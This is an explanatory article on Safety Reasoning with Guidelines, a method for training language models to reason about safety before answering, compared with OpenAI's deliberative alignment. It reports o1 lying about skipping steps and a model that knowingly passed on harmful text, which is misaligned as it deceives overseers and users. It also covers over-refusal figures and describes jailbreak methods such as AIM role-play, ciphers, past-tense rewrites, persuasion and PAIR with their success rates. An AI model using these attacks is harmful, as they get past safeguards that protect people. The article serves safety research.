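# Safety Reasoning with Guidelines: training language models to reason about safety before they answer

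## Refusal training and the 2025 diagnosis of why it fails on disguised requests

Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG) trains large language models to reason about whether a request is safe before they answer it. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) proposed the method at the International Conference on Machine Learning to address a well-known weakness in safety-trained models, which usually decline a harmful request when it is stated plainly but often comply when it is disguised.

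The weakness comes from how developers train a model to be safe. They first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, from which it learns a lot about dangerous things, including that people consider them dangerous. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In refusal training, those examples pair harmful requests with a short, direct refusal, usually some version of "I'm sorry". Developers also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, since otherwise the model would learn to refuse everything.

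A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or reframes a harmful request so that a safety-trained model complies. A plainly worded harmful request is in-distribution because it resembles the examples in the refusal training. A type of jailbreak missing from those examples is an out-of-distribution attack. Researchers usually measure a model's safety against both with the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer.

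### What got past refusals before 2025

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early systematic account of why safety training fails, identifying two causes. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly, as well as for being safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. Role-play jailbreaks do this with dense instructions for playing a character who has no rules. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to decode an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. Attacks based on these two ideas worked on over 96% of the prompts they tried against leading models of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They also warned that larger models would not fix the problem and might widen the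 mismatch.

Persuasion can also get harmful requests past refusal training. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to authority or emotion, and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests with them. The rewrites succeeded over 92% of the time within 10 trials on Llama-2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

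The simplest disguise is grammatical. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about the past, with up to 20 rewrites per request. An attack counted as successful if any of the 20 drew an unsafe reply. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the past-tense ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 0% and 53%, and for Llama-3 8B 0% and 27%. (GPT-4 did the judging here. A stricter judge, Llama-3 70B, put GPT-4o at 65%.)

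Their follow-up experiment is the best early evidence that refusal training fails on disguised requests because its examples don't cover them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals, and once such examples made up 5% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero. Over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, rose from 3% to 22% on a set of borderline cases. So the model could learn to refuse past-tense requests, but its earlier training had not included examples of them. Training against one disguise at a time does not scale, though, because attackers can always invent another.

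Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried the past-tense attack on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The attack still worked on 78% of the requests, although many answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker. When it succeeded, the summary of the model's reasoning typically included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered it anyway as a matter of history.

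All of these numbers are for models that newer ones have replaced, but *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists persuasive rewrites, long conversations and obfuscation among the attacks that still get past frontier models.

Two defences from 2024 recur throughout the SRG paper, and both act on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Latent adversarial training (LAT) distorts the activations during training to push the model towards a harmful answer, and trains it to refuse anyway (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*). Representation rerouting (RR) trains the model so that the activations behind harmful output turn away from their original direction, which cuts the answer off partway (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*).

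### Asking the same model 64 times

Wang and colleagues tested whether a refusal-trained model is unable to handle disguised requests or fails to use knowledge it already has. They started with the base version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and no safety training. They fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, using GPT-4o to generate all the responses. The small training set had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, and the large set had 5,000 and 30,000.

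They then tested it on plainly worded harmful requests and on four kinds of disguise. Jailbreak Chat inserts requests into the 50 most upvoted templates from a jailbreak-sharing website, typically role-play. In SelfCipher, the model is told that the conversation is in cipher, assigned a role and given a few harmful question-and-answer pairs as a pattern to follow. The other two are the past-tense and persuasive attacks described above. A classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe based on the answer and the original, undisguised request.

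Such tests usually use greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable next token and so gives one fixed answer per prompt. Wang and colleagues added best-of-N sampling. They drew N answers per prompt at random from the model's probabilities, with N between 4 and 128, and counted the attack as failed if at least one answer was safe. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for the model fine-tuned on the large set. Its last column is calculated from the N = 8 column, as explained below.

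| Test set (number of prompts) | Greedy | N = 8 | N = 64 | N = 64 if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (200) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat (200) | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| SelfCipher (200) | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense (100) | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Persuasive attack (50) | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 2.8 |

Wang and colleagues infer from the steep fall between the greedy column and N = 64 that the model learned enough about harm in pretraining, but that refusal training fails to bring out this knowledge, which they call "latent safety knowledge", reliably.

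The attack success rate does fall, but much of that fall would happen even if the model rarely refused. Suppose a model refuses every prompt 5% of the time and gives an unsafe answer otherwise. The chance that it never refuses in 64 tries is 0.95^64, so its attack success rate at N = 64 would be about 4%, slightly lower than the real model's 5.0% on Jailbreak Chat. A low rate at N = 64 therefore shows that the model can refuse, but doesn't show that it is likely to.

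Some prompts are also much harder for the model than others. If a prompt draws a safe answer with probability p on each try, all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For the persuasive attack, the rate is 64% at N = 8. If all 50 prompts were equally hard, the rate at N = 64 would be 0.64^8, or about 3%, because 64 tries are eight batches of eight. The reported rate is 32%, or 16 prompts instead of the predicted one or two. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but chance doesn't produce a gap that size.

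Some prompts yield a safe answer within a few tries, while about a third yielded none in 64. For a prompt to have at least a 50% chance of 64 failures in a row, its probability of a safe answer must be about 1% or less per try. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in repeated attempts at maths problems and jailbreaks. The failure rate on each prompt falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over many prompts can fall much more slowly, because a few very hard ones come to dominate it. For the third of the persuasive prompts that never yielded a safe answer, this experiment provides no support for the claim that the model has the knowledge to refuse.

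A single safe answer also does not show that the model knows the request is harmful. Fine-tuning on thousands of refusals presumably leaves a model with some small probability of starting with "I'm sorry" whatever the prompt. Sampling the same model 64 times on harmless requests in the same disguises would show how much this matters. If it refused those just as often, the refusals would not be evidence that it recognizes harm. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. Their judge also has only two labels, so it probably counts answers that misunderstand the request or wander off topic as safe. Wei and colleagues gave such answers a third label, "unclear". The greedy column is not quite the right baseline either, because the sampled answers differ in decoding setting as well as in number of tries. The natural comparison, a single random sample per prompt, is missing.

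One result does support the paper's diagnosis. The same refusal training was given to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, which must know at least as much about harm as the small one. Under greedy decoding, the larger model did worse on Jailbreak Chat (70.0%) and much worse on SelfCipher (94.5%), though better on the past-tense and persuasive attacks. If missing knowledge were the bottleneck, it should have done better on every attack. The comparison isn't clean, because the larger model got a lighter form of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights. Still, the result also fits the earlier warning that larger models are better at playing a character or following a cipher game, but their refusals don't improve to match.

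Best-of-N understates the risk of a model in use, because an attacker who can retry needs only one unsafe answer. Most of the jailbreak literature, including Schaeffer and colleagues, therefore counts a series of attempts as successful if any one of them succeeds. By that count, a model that answers safely 95% of the time on each try gives an attacker with 64 tries a 96% chance of success. Wang and colleagues use their version of best-of-N to diagnose a model, which is legitimate, but the 5.0% it produces is not an estimate of risk.

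### The domain-adaptation bound

Their second argument tries to explain why the knowledge goes unused. It borrows from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with classifiers that learn from one kind of data and then face another. The core result goes back to 2006 and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. In the informal version that Wang and colleagues use, it reads

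$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

The left-hand side of the bound is the error on the new data, here the attack success rate on disguised requests. The right-hand side has three terms and is an upper limit on that error.

The term ε_train, the error on plainly worded harmful requests like those in the training data, is already small. Wang and colleagues argue that a larger training set shrinks it further and thereby helps on disguised requests, but their greedy-decoding results for the 8B model are mixed. Going from the small training set to the large one cut the attack success rate from 7.5% to 3.5% on plain requests and from 66% to 50% on past-tense ones. But the rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% on Jailbreak Chat (a difference of 28 prompts), from 50% to 58% on SelfCipher, and from 84% to 92% on the persuasive attack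 (a difference of only four).

The middle term, d, is the divergence, which measures how far apart the training requests and the test requests lie in the model's internal representation. In an expanded treatment from 2010, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues define it as, roughly, large if some classifier of the permitted kind can tell the two sets apart from their representations alone, and zero if no such classifier can tell them apart at all. One can estimate it from a finite sample by training such a classifier and measuring how well it separates the two sets.

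The last term, λ, is the irreducible error, which remains even for the best single rule applied to both kinds of request. Wang and colleagues link it to the model's inherent capacity. On a sympathetic reading, the sampling experiment therefore suggests that λ is small, because it shows that the model can refuse disguised requests. If so, and with ε_train also small, the divergence is the only remaining explanation for the failures.

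If all three terms are small, the test error must be small too. But a large divergence only raises the upper bound, and the test error may be anywhere below it. A large divergence is therefore consistent with failure on disguised requests but doesn't explain it.

### The plots

Wang and colleagues studied the divergence by recording activations from the 22nd layer of several models as the models processed plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests and helpful requests. They then used principal component analysis to reduce the activations from thousands of dimensions to the two along which they varied most, and plotted each request as a point.

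For the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests form a cluster well apart from the helpful ones, but disguised requests are mixed in with the helpful ones. For the RR and LAT models, both kinds of harmful request are clearly separated from the helpful ones and closer to each other. The model trained with SRG shows much the same pattern. These results are consistent across the plots from layers 15, 17 and 20. Wang and colleagues conclude that RR, LAT and SRG produce a smaller divergence, and that plain refusal training leads the model to rely on "superficial shortcuts".

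The plots are suggestive, but the paper judges the divergence by eye instead of measuring it, although the theory includes a way to estimate it. Clouds of points that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in others. The models also differ in more than the training method. The RR and LAT versions started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained, while the refusal-trained one started from a base model. A plot of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with neither defence would have shown how much of the separation was already there.

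A small divergence would not be enough in any case. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the two sets of data line up perfectly, yet every classifier that does well on the training set does badly on the test set, because the alignment puts points with opposite labels in the same place. The equivalent here would be a model that moves every role-play prompt into the harmful region, including those from novelists. That model would look excellent in the plots, because they include no harmless requests in disguise.

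It is also unclear what the clouds represent. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, requests cluster by whether they are harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse. Wang and colleagues do not state which token they used. If they used the last token of the prompt, disguised requests sit among helpful ones because the model is about to answer both, and the plot shows the same thing as the attack success rate.

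The clean gap between plain harmful and helpful requests may itself depend heavily on wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, trained simple classifiers on activations to detect malicious prompts and got over 98% accuracy on prompts from the same datasets. The team then replaced the harmful content of the prompts with something innocent and kept the sentence structure. On one such set, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, so the classifier flagged about four in five harmless prompts as malicious. Rephrasing the same harmless prompts brought accuracy back to 96%. This demonstrates a shortcut in a detector attached to a model, but not in the model's own refusals. For the refusals, "superficial shortcuts" remains an interpretation, because *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* never identifies a shortcut or shows that removing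 it changes the outcome. The closest thing to evidence comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found that the past-tense attack fails more often in categories such as harassment and adult content, and suspected that conspicuous words make those requests easier to recognize.

The broader claim that models recognize harm and comply anyway has better support from research that tests for this recognition directly. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken a model's internal refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal largely intact. A detector using the harmfulness signal in the model Qwen2 was right on 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, the type that refusal-trained models handle worst. They also tested whether the signal reflects more than a request's wording. When they artificially strengthened it on a harmless request, the model's answer to whether the request could cause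 harm changed from no to yes. Strengthening the refusal signal generally did not change the answer.

Chua and colleagues tracked both signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a less uniform pattern. Role-play prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, which fits the 2025 diagnosis. Requests hidden in computer code suppressed both, so the model had no recognition of harm to act on when it began to answer. Prompts that another language model had reworded until they worked suppressed the harm signal but not the refusal signal. In all three cases, the harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, though more weakly for the code, but by then the model had already committed to complying. If models tend to recognize harm only after writing some text, the content of that text matters, and SRG fills it with reasoning about the request.

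## How the method works and how it differs from deliberative alignment

OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment in December 2024, two months before the first version of the SRG paper appeared, and used it to train its reasoning models o1 and o3. SRG follows much the same procedure, so this section describes OpenAI's method first.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes the failures of ordinary safety training to two causes. Models have to answer immediately, without reasoning through difficult requests. They also have to infer the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples, because they aren't shown the rules themselves.

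Deliberative alignment therefore trains the model on the text of a specification, a written policy on how to respond to each category of request, such as fraud or self-harm. The training has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes a prompt that raises a safety issue, puts the specification for that category in front of it, and has the model write out its reasoning and an answer.
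3. A reward model, which scores the output of other models, grades each example with the specification at hand. OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts on its own, the same reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

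The deletion in step 4 matters most because the reasoning then refers to a policy that is no longer in the prompt, so the model can reproduce the reasoning only by learning the policy's content. Earlier methods such as Anthropic's constitutional AI also started from written principles, but according to OpenAI, they used those principles only to label training data.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The user asks how to take payments for a porn site without being traced by the police, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, checks the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and decides to refuse.

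OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It found that o1 was better at refusing jailbreaks and less prone to over-refusal, two goals that usually conflict, and reported that o1 generalized well to out-of-distribution requests. But o1 was a reasoning model and the others were not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the specification from the effect of thinking first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, added that people had designed the jailbreaks in these tests against models without deliberative alignment, and that new ones aimed at o1's reasoning would follow.

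The reward model in the last stage scores the answer without seeing the reasoning, as Halstead and Westover point out in a post on deception in OpenAI's reasoning models. A talk on a later use of the method, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, explains that if training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reasoning that fools the grader. But Halstead and Westover argue that hiding the reasoning from the grader may reward lying about it, because the grader can't tell when an answer misdescribes it. They asked o1 and o1-preview to work through computer code by hand and then say whether they had skipped any steps. On all five versions of the prompt, o1 lied about this more often than o1-preview. They say OpenAI left out the reinforcement learning stage for o1-preview, so the result fits their theory, though the two models may differ in other ways too.

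That detail is also relevant to o1-preview's weakness to the past-tense attack. If Halstead and Westover are right, o1-preview learned to reason about safety from fine-tuning alone, as models trained with SRG do.

### From a request to a training example

SRG uses a stronger model, the teacher, to write training examples for another model, the student. In the main experiments, the teacher is GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues give it a harmful request, x, preceded by the guidelines, C, which are general instructions on how to reason about requests, whatever kind of harm they involve. The teacher returns its reasoning, T, and a final answer, y. The requests are all plainly worded, so every disguise in the later tests is new to the student.

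The next step is rejection sampling, which means generating examples and keeping only those that pass a check. Here an example has to pass two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the reasoning T follows the guidelines C, and Llama-Guard-3 then assesses whether the answer y is a refusal. Wang and colleagues applied neither check to the answers to ordinary requests.

An answer can pass the check without refusing, because Llama-Guard-3 can still label it safe. Llama-Guard-3 is also the judge in the experiments, so SRG trains on answers that the judge has already labeled safe. Wang and colleagues describe no such filter for the refusals in their refusal-training baseline. SRG's advantage from this is probably small, since any judge would accept "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", but using a different judge for the tests would have removed the doubt.

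The last step is context distillation: generate answers with instructions in the prompt, then train on those answers with the instructions removed. The student sees x without C and learns to produce T and y anyway. Its training objective is the usual one for fine-tuning, the negative log-likelihood, averaged over the training set D:

$$\min_\theta \; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,T,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(T,y\mid x)$$

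Here p_θ(T, y | x) is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to the whole text of T followed by y when its prompt is x. (The paper prints the formula without the logarithm, presumably by mistake.) The log-likelihood splits into two parts:

$$\log p_\theta(T,y\mid x)=\log p_\theta(T\mid x)+\log p_\theta(y\mid x,T)$$

The first part rewards the student for reasoning like the teacher, and the second rewards it for giving the teacher's answer after that reasoning. Refusal training has no reasoning T, so it can only teach the model to go directly from the prompt x to the answer y.

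Both parts are sums over tokens, but T typically has several hundred tokens, while a short refusal has about ten. With 700 tokens of reasoning, the refusal would make up under 2% of the total sum, so nearly all of the training signal is about how to reason.

The objective does not require the answer to depend on the reasoning T. Every harmful request in the training set comes with a safe answer, so a student could learn to refuse based on the request x alone and generate T without using it. Experiments are the way to find out whether trained models do this.

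When the student is in use, Wang and colleagues hide T, and the user sees only y.

### What the guidelines say

The guidelines are less about safety than the method's name suggests. Wang and colleagues adapted them from prompt templates they found on GitHub and X, and one line still has the model write out "all calculations".

The basic text has the model put its thinking between tags, split the task into steps and count down from a budget of six, with the option of asking for more. The model should explore several approaches and adjust to what it finds. It may also "boldly analyze" toxic requests, on the grounds that the user can't see the thinking.

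For safety, the method adds reflection and a final check. In reflection, the model regularly comments on its own progress and gives its work a safety score from 0 to 1. In the final check, at the end of its reasoning, the model finds its lowest score and adjusts the answer accordingly. Wang and colleagues added this check because early models would score their own text as dangerous and then give the dangerous answer anyway. The guidelines divide the scores into three bands, and sample outputs in the first version of the paper, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), show the full final-check instructions for each band.

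| Safety score | Meaning in the guidelines | Instruction in the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Extremely safe, continue | No more changes needed |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Some potential danger, or serious ethical issues | Remove toxic content and show only what is harmless |
| Below 0.5 | Seriously toxic, must not reach the public | Refuse outright and show none of the reasoning |

### The shoplifting example

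Wang and colleagues print one training example at length, a request for the best way to shoplift from a jewellery shop. The reasoning begins with a statement that this is theft and that helping would be unethical. It then lists harmless steps, such as explaining the legal consequences of shoplifting and discussing the ethics of theft, with a few sentences on each. The reasoning also includes favourable reflections on these steps, for instance that the legal consequences are a good deterrent, and a safety score of 0.95 for the ethics step.

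The lowest score in the final check is 0.9, even though the request is for help with a crime, because the score rates the model's own reasoning, and a paragraph about why theft is wrong is safe. By the bands alone, the model should answer, and it first concludes that it should, then reverses itself. The printed example cuts this passage short, but a sample output in the first version shows it in full for a request about how to cause a person the most pain. There the model concludes that it should refuse because the query itself is unethical, even though its thoughts contain almost nothing unethical. The refusal therefore comes from a separate judgement about the request, not from the score.

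That sample ends with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that". The answer in the shoplifting example is gentler, warning of arrest and a criminal record and suggesting saving up, buying second-hand or making one's own jewellery.

The scores are most useful when the reasoning goes wrong. In another sample from the first version, a role-play prompt tells the trained model to be AIM, an amoral chatbot that never refuses, and to explain how to disable an animal for a trophy. The model writes that this is unethical and illegal, but then goes along with the role-play for several steps, covering firearms and traps, while its safety scores fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The final check picks out the 0.1, a score that requires an outright refusal.

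Unlike o1's reasoning, which decoded the cipher and examined the underlying request, the reasoning here was fooled by the disguise. Only the final check kept the harmful text from the user. The defence therefore depends partly on hiding T, which isn't possible when people run an open model on their own computers. The paper's attack success rates cover only y, so a case like this would count as a complete success for SRG.

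### A procedure without a rulebook

For most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues used only what they call "reasoning patterns" as guidelines. They use the term loosely, but it evidently covers the whole procedure of reflection, scores and the final check, because the small-dataset results of their main 8B model are identical to those they list elsewhere for a model trained with all three. These guidelines did not include a list of things to look for in a request, so the main models learned a procedure for thinking about requests rather than a body of safety rules.

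In later experiments they added an "extra" set of guidelines, which lowered the attack success rate further on most attacks. It raises the budget to 15 steps and has the model consider ten dimensions of each request:

- user intent (malicious, mistaken or legitimate)
- role awareness, meaning which role suits the model in the situation, such as assistant or moderator
- historical context
- social values
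- cultural sensitivity
- fairness and bias
- legal compliance
- user safety
- threat detection, for example of social engineering
- information filtering, to avoid disclosing confidential data

Even without this list, the student learns judgments about what is harmful, because the teacher's reasoning is full of them. OpenAI had already safety-trained the teacher, GPT-4o, and the student trains on its explanations of why shoplifting is wrong or what makes a request suspicious. The refusal-trained baseline also learned from GPT-4o, but only from its short refusals.

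SRG trains the student model on thousands of GPT-4o's explanations, which complicates the paper's main thesis that the method draws out latent safety knowledge. A student that does better after this training may be using what it already knew more reliably, or it may have learned something new from the explanations. The comparison with refusal training can't distinguish between these possibilities. Training a student on reasoning it wrote itself under the guidelines would be a much better test.

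### The two methods compared

Deliberative alignment is closer to that arrangement because OpenAI trains the same model that writes the reasoning, although the specification gives that model new information too. The table lists this and the other differences.

| | Deliberative alignment | SRG |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt when generating data | Specification for the category of the request | The same general guidelines for every request |
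| Starting model | A reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data | Mainly the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B and 70B |
| Writer of the reasoning | The starting model itself | A separate teacher, mainly GPT-4o |
| Filter | Reward model with access to the specification | One model for the reasoning, another for the answer |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, with the same reward model | None |
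| What the developers disclosed | Procedure and results, with policies described as internal | Guidelines, models, datasets and training settings |

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues emphasize how the text of their guidelines differs from that of a specification. They write that a specification prescribes a response for each category. For example, the fraud policy would have the model directly refuse a request about manipulating elderly people into buying health supplements. Their own guidelines are general and help a model reason about a request from several angles, such as intent, background and role. They believe that defending against jailbreaks requires this broader view, and cite their results on out-of-distribution attacks as support.

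The argument for general guidelines is reasonable. A rule about fraud helps only if the model recognizes that a request is about fraud, and a good disguise prevents that. Instructions to consider who is asking, and why, address the disguise directly. But the angles in the appendix come from the extra set, and most of the paper's results come from models trained without it. Those results support reasoning step by step with a safety check at the end. They offer little support for the claim that general guidelines work better than a specification.

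OpenAI values deliberative alignment partly because its specification can set out in detail when a model should comply, refuse or give a partial, safe answer. SRG's guidelines leave these decisions to the teacher's judgement. This matters a good deal for a question about drug doses, where sensible policies differ, but hardly at all for a disguised request for bomb instructions, which any policy would forbid.

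The lack of reinforcement learning may be the larger difference in practice. In fine-tuning, the student only imitates the teacher's reasoning, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs. Wang and colleagues left it out because they lacked the computing power, but they expect it would help, because sampling several answers from an SRG model already turns up more safe ones. One difficulty they see is that a safety question, unlike a maths problem, usually has no correct answer to check against, so they suggest using the guidelines as extra criteria for the reward.

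Their appendix also claims that deliberative alignment "does not explicitly detail" how to generate the reasoning data. This is too strong, because OpenAI's December 2024 announcement had already described how the company inserts the specification, generates and filters the examples, and then removes the specification. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI paper on a successor method that rewards safe, helpful answers instead of correct refusals. It describes the same steps and adds that the prompt tells the model to consult the specification, decide whether to comply or refuse, and then answer.

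Other researchers had also followed the recipe before the SRG paper came out at the conference. *STAR-1* (2025) compiled policies for eight categories of harm from the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted requests into the categories, and the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning for about 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy.

SRG adds a version that outsiders can inspect closely, with printed guidelines and students built on open models, but the printed text is not quite enough to rebuild the data. For the final check, the guidelines include only an instruction to revisit the thinking and refine the answer. Yet the check has nearly the same wording across examples, including a block labelled "HINT" that lists the three bands. Wang and colleagues probably inserted a fixed template, which may matter a lot because the AIM example depends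 heavily on that check.

Wang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two methods. Their pipeline could support a fairly well-controlled one that keeps the student, the teacher and the requests the same and replaces the guidelines, in both the prompt and the filter, with a specification for each category.

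## What the 2025 experiments found

### SRG against refusal training

Wang and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1 8B and 70B with each method on the large dataset. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, under greedy decoding.

| Test set (number of prompts) | 8B, refusal training | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusal training | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (200) | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
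| Jailbreak Chat (200) | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| SelfCipher (200) | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense (100) | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasive attack (50) | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

The paper reports an average reduction of 46.3 percentage points for the 8B model and 54.8 for the 70B model. The reductions in its table average about 45 and 54 points across the four disguises, a difference too small to matter.

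The gains are large but vary by type of attack. SRG stops nearly all the role-play and cipher attacks, but the 8B model still gives an unsafe answer to 22 of the 50 persuasive prompts. In one of the paper's examples of these prompts, a self-described forensic scientist asks for a sample social media post encouraging drunk driving or drug use, saying it will help prevent such behavior. Reasoning probably helps less here because the prompts give a reason for the harmful request, and a model that considers the user's intent may accept that reason.

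All these rates depend on labels from Llama-Guard-3-8B. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) compared the model's labels with those of human raters and found 78% agreement, slightly more than the 75% among the raters themselves. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe. Such errors would raise the rates for both methods, so they can't explain SRG's drop to zero on SelfCipher. Wang and colleagues also mention some human evaluation but give no results from it.

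Comparing these rates with those in other papers is much riskier. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when a language model graded whether the answers gave specific, convincing help.

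More training data lowered SRG's attack success rate on every test. For the 8B model, the rate on the persuasive attack fell from 72% with the small dataset to 44% with the large one. With refusal training, more data raised the rate on Jailbreak Chat at both model sizes, from 55% to 70% for the 70B model. Harmful requests make up 14% of the large dataset and 24% of the small one, so the refusal-trained models may have become more compliant because they saw relatively more examples of compliance. SRG improved despite a similar change in the mix of requests.

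Wang and colleagues trained three other base models, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. With the large dataset, SRG cut compliance on Jailbreak Chat from 49.5–66.5% to 4.5–19%, and on SelfCipher from around 90% to under 4%. The exception was Gemma with the small dataset, which complied with 39% of plain harmful requests after SRG and 30.5% after refusal training. The paper reports no results outside the Llama family for past-tense or persuasive attacks, the two where SRG was weakest.

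### Which part of the reasoning matters

To find out what each part of the guidelines contributes, Wang and colleagues trained versions of SRG with some parts left out. They used the small dataset and three of the test sets.

| Training | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak Chat | SelfCipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 7.5 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| SRG, step-by-step reasoning only | 2.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
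| SRG, with reflection and safety scores | 1.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| SRG, with the final check as well | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Step-by-step reasoning alone nearly defeats SelfCipher, but it makes no real difference on Jailbreak Chat, where the two results, 30.0% and 31.5%, differ by three prompts. Most of the improvement on Jailbreak Chat comes from the reflection and scores, and the final check stops over half of the attacks that still succeed.

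The paper's sample outputs illustrate why. A role-play prompt asks for help planning violence and demands two answers, one from a character without rules. The model trained only to reason in steps writes that the request is illegal and harmful, then complies. The model with reflection and scores drafts the character's answer, calls it extremely harmful, scores its safety at 0.0 and presents it to the user anyway. The full SRG model also drafts harmful text, with a score of 0.3, but refuses after checking the score in its final step.

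In these examples, the models have already brought out their latent safety knowledge by writing that the content is harmful, but their answers do not reliably follow that judgement. Wang and colleagues distinguish between eliciting knowledge and using it, and using it appears to be harder on role-play attacks.

The paper describes these models as Llama-3-8B with a lighter form of fine-tuning, but the results for refusal training and full SRG are identical to those of the fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. If the partial versions started from a different model or were fine-tuned differently, that could explain some of the differences in results.

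### An attacker that revises its prompts

The main tests use disguises fixed in advance, whereas PAIR is an automated attack in which one language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the attacker on 50 harmful requests, with 20 parallel lines of attack and three rounds in each. A model counted as defending against a request only if it withstood all 60 prompts.

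| Model | PAIR | PAIR, with one added sentence of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, refusal training | 96 | 96 |
| 70B, refusal training | 94 | 84 |
| 8B, SRG | 68 | 14 |
| 70B, SRG | 58 | 4 |

SRG does better than refusal training, but without the added sentence, PAIR still breaks it on more than half of the requests. PAIR makes so many attempts that a model can fail this test while resisting nearly every prompt. If each of 60 prompts had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time. PAIR's prompts are not independent, because the attacker learns from the replies, but the calculation shows why the 68% result doesn't mean that SRG resists PAIR's individual prompts less well than the persuasive ones.

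The second column shows the results after a change made following the first test. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful attacks set up an invented role or scenario, so they put a sentence before each query telling the model to pay attention to safety and ethics "even in virtual situation". This sentence did little for the refusal-trained models. The lower figures for SRG models show that they can use new guidance, not that they resist unforeseen attacks. That is still useful to a developer who needs to respond to an attack discovered after release without retraining the model.

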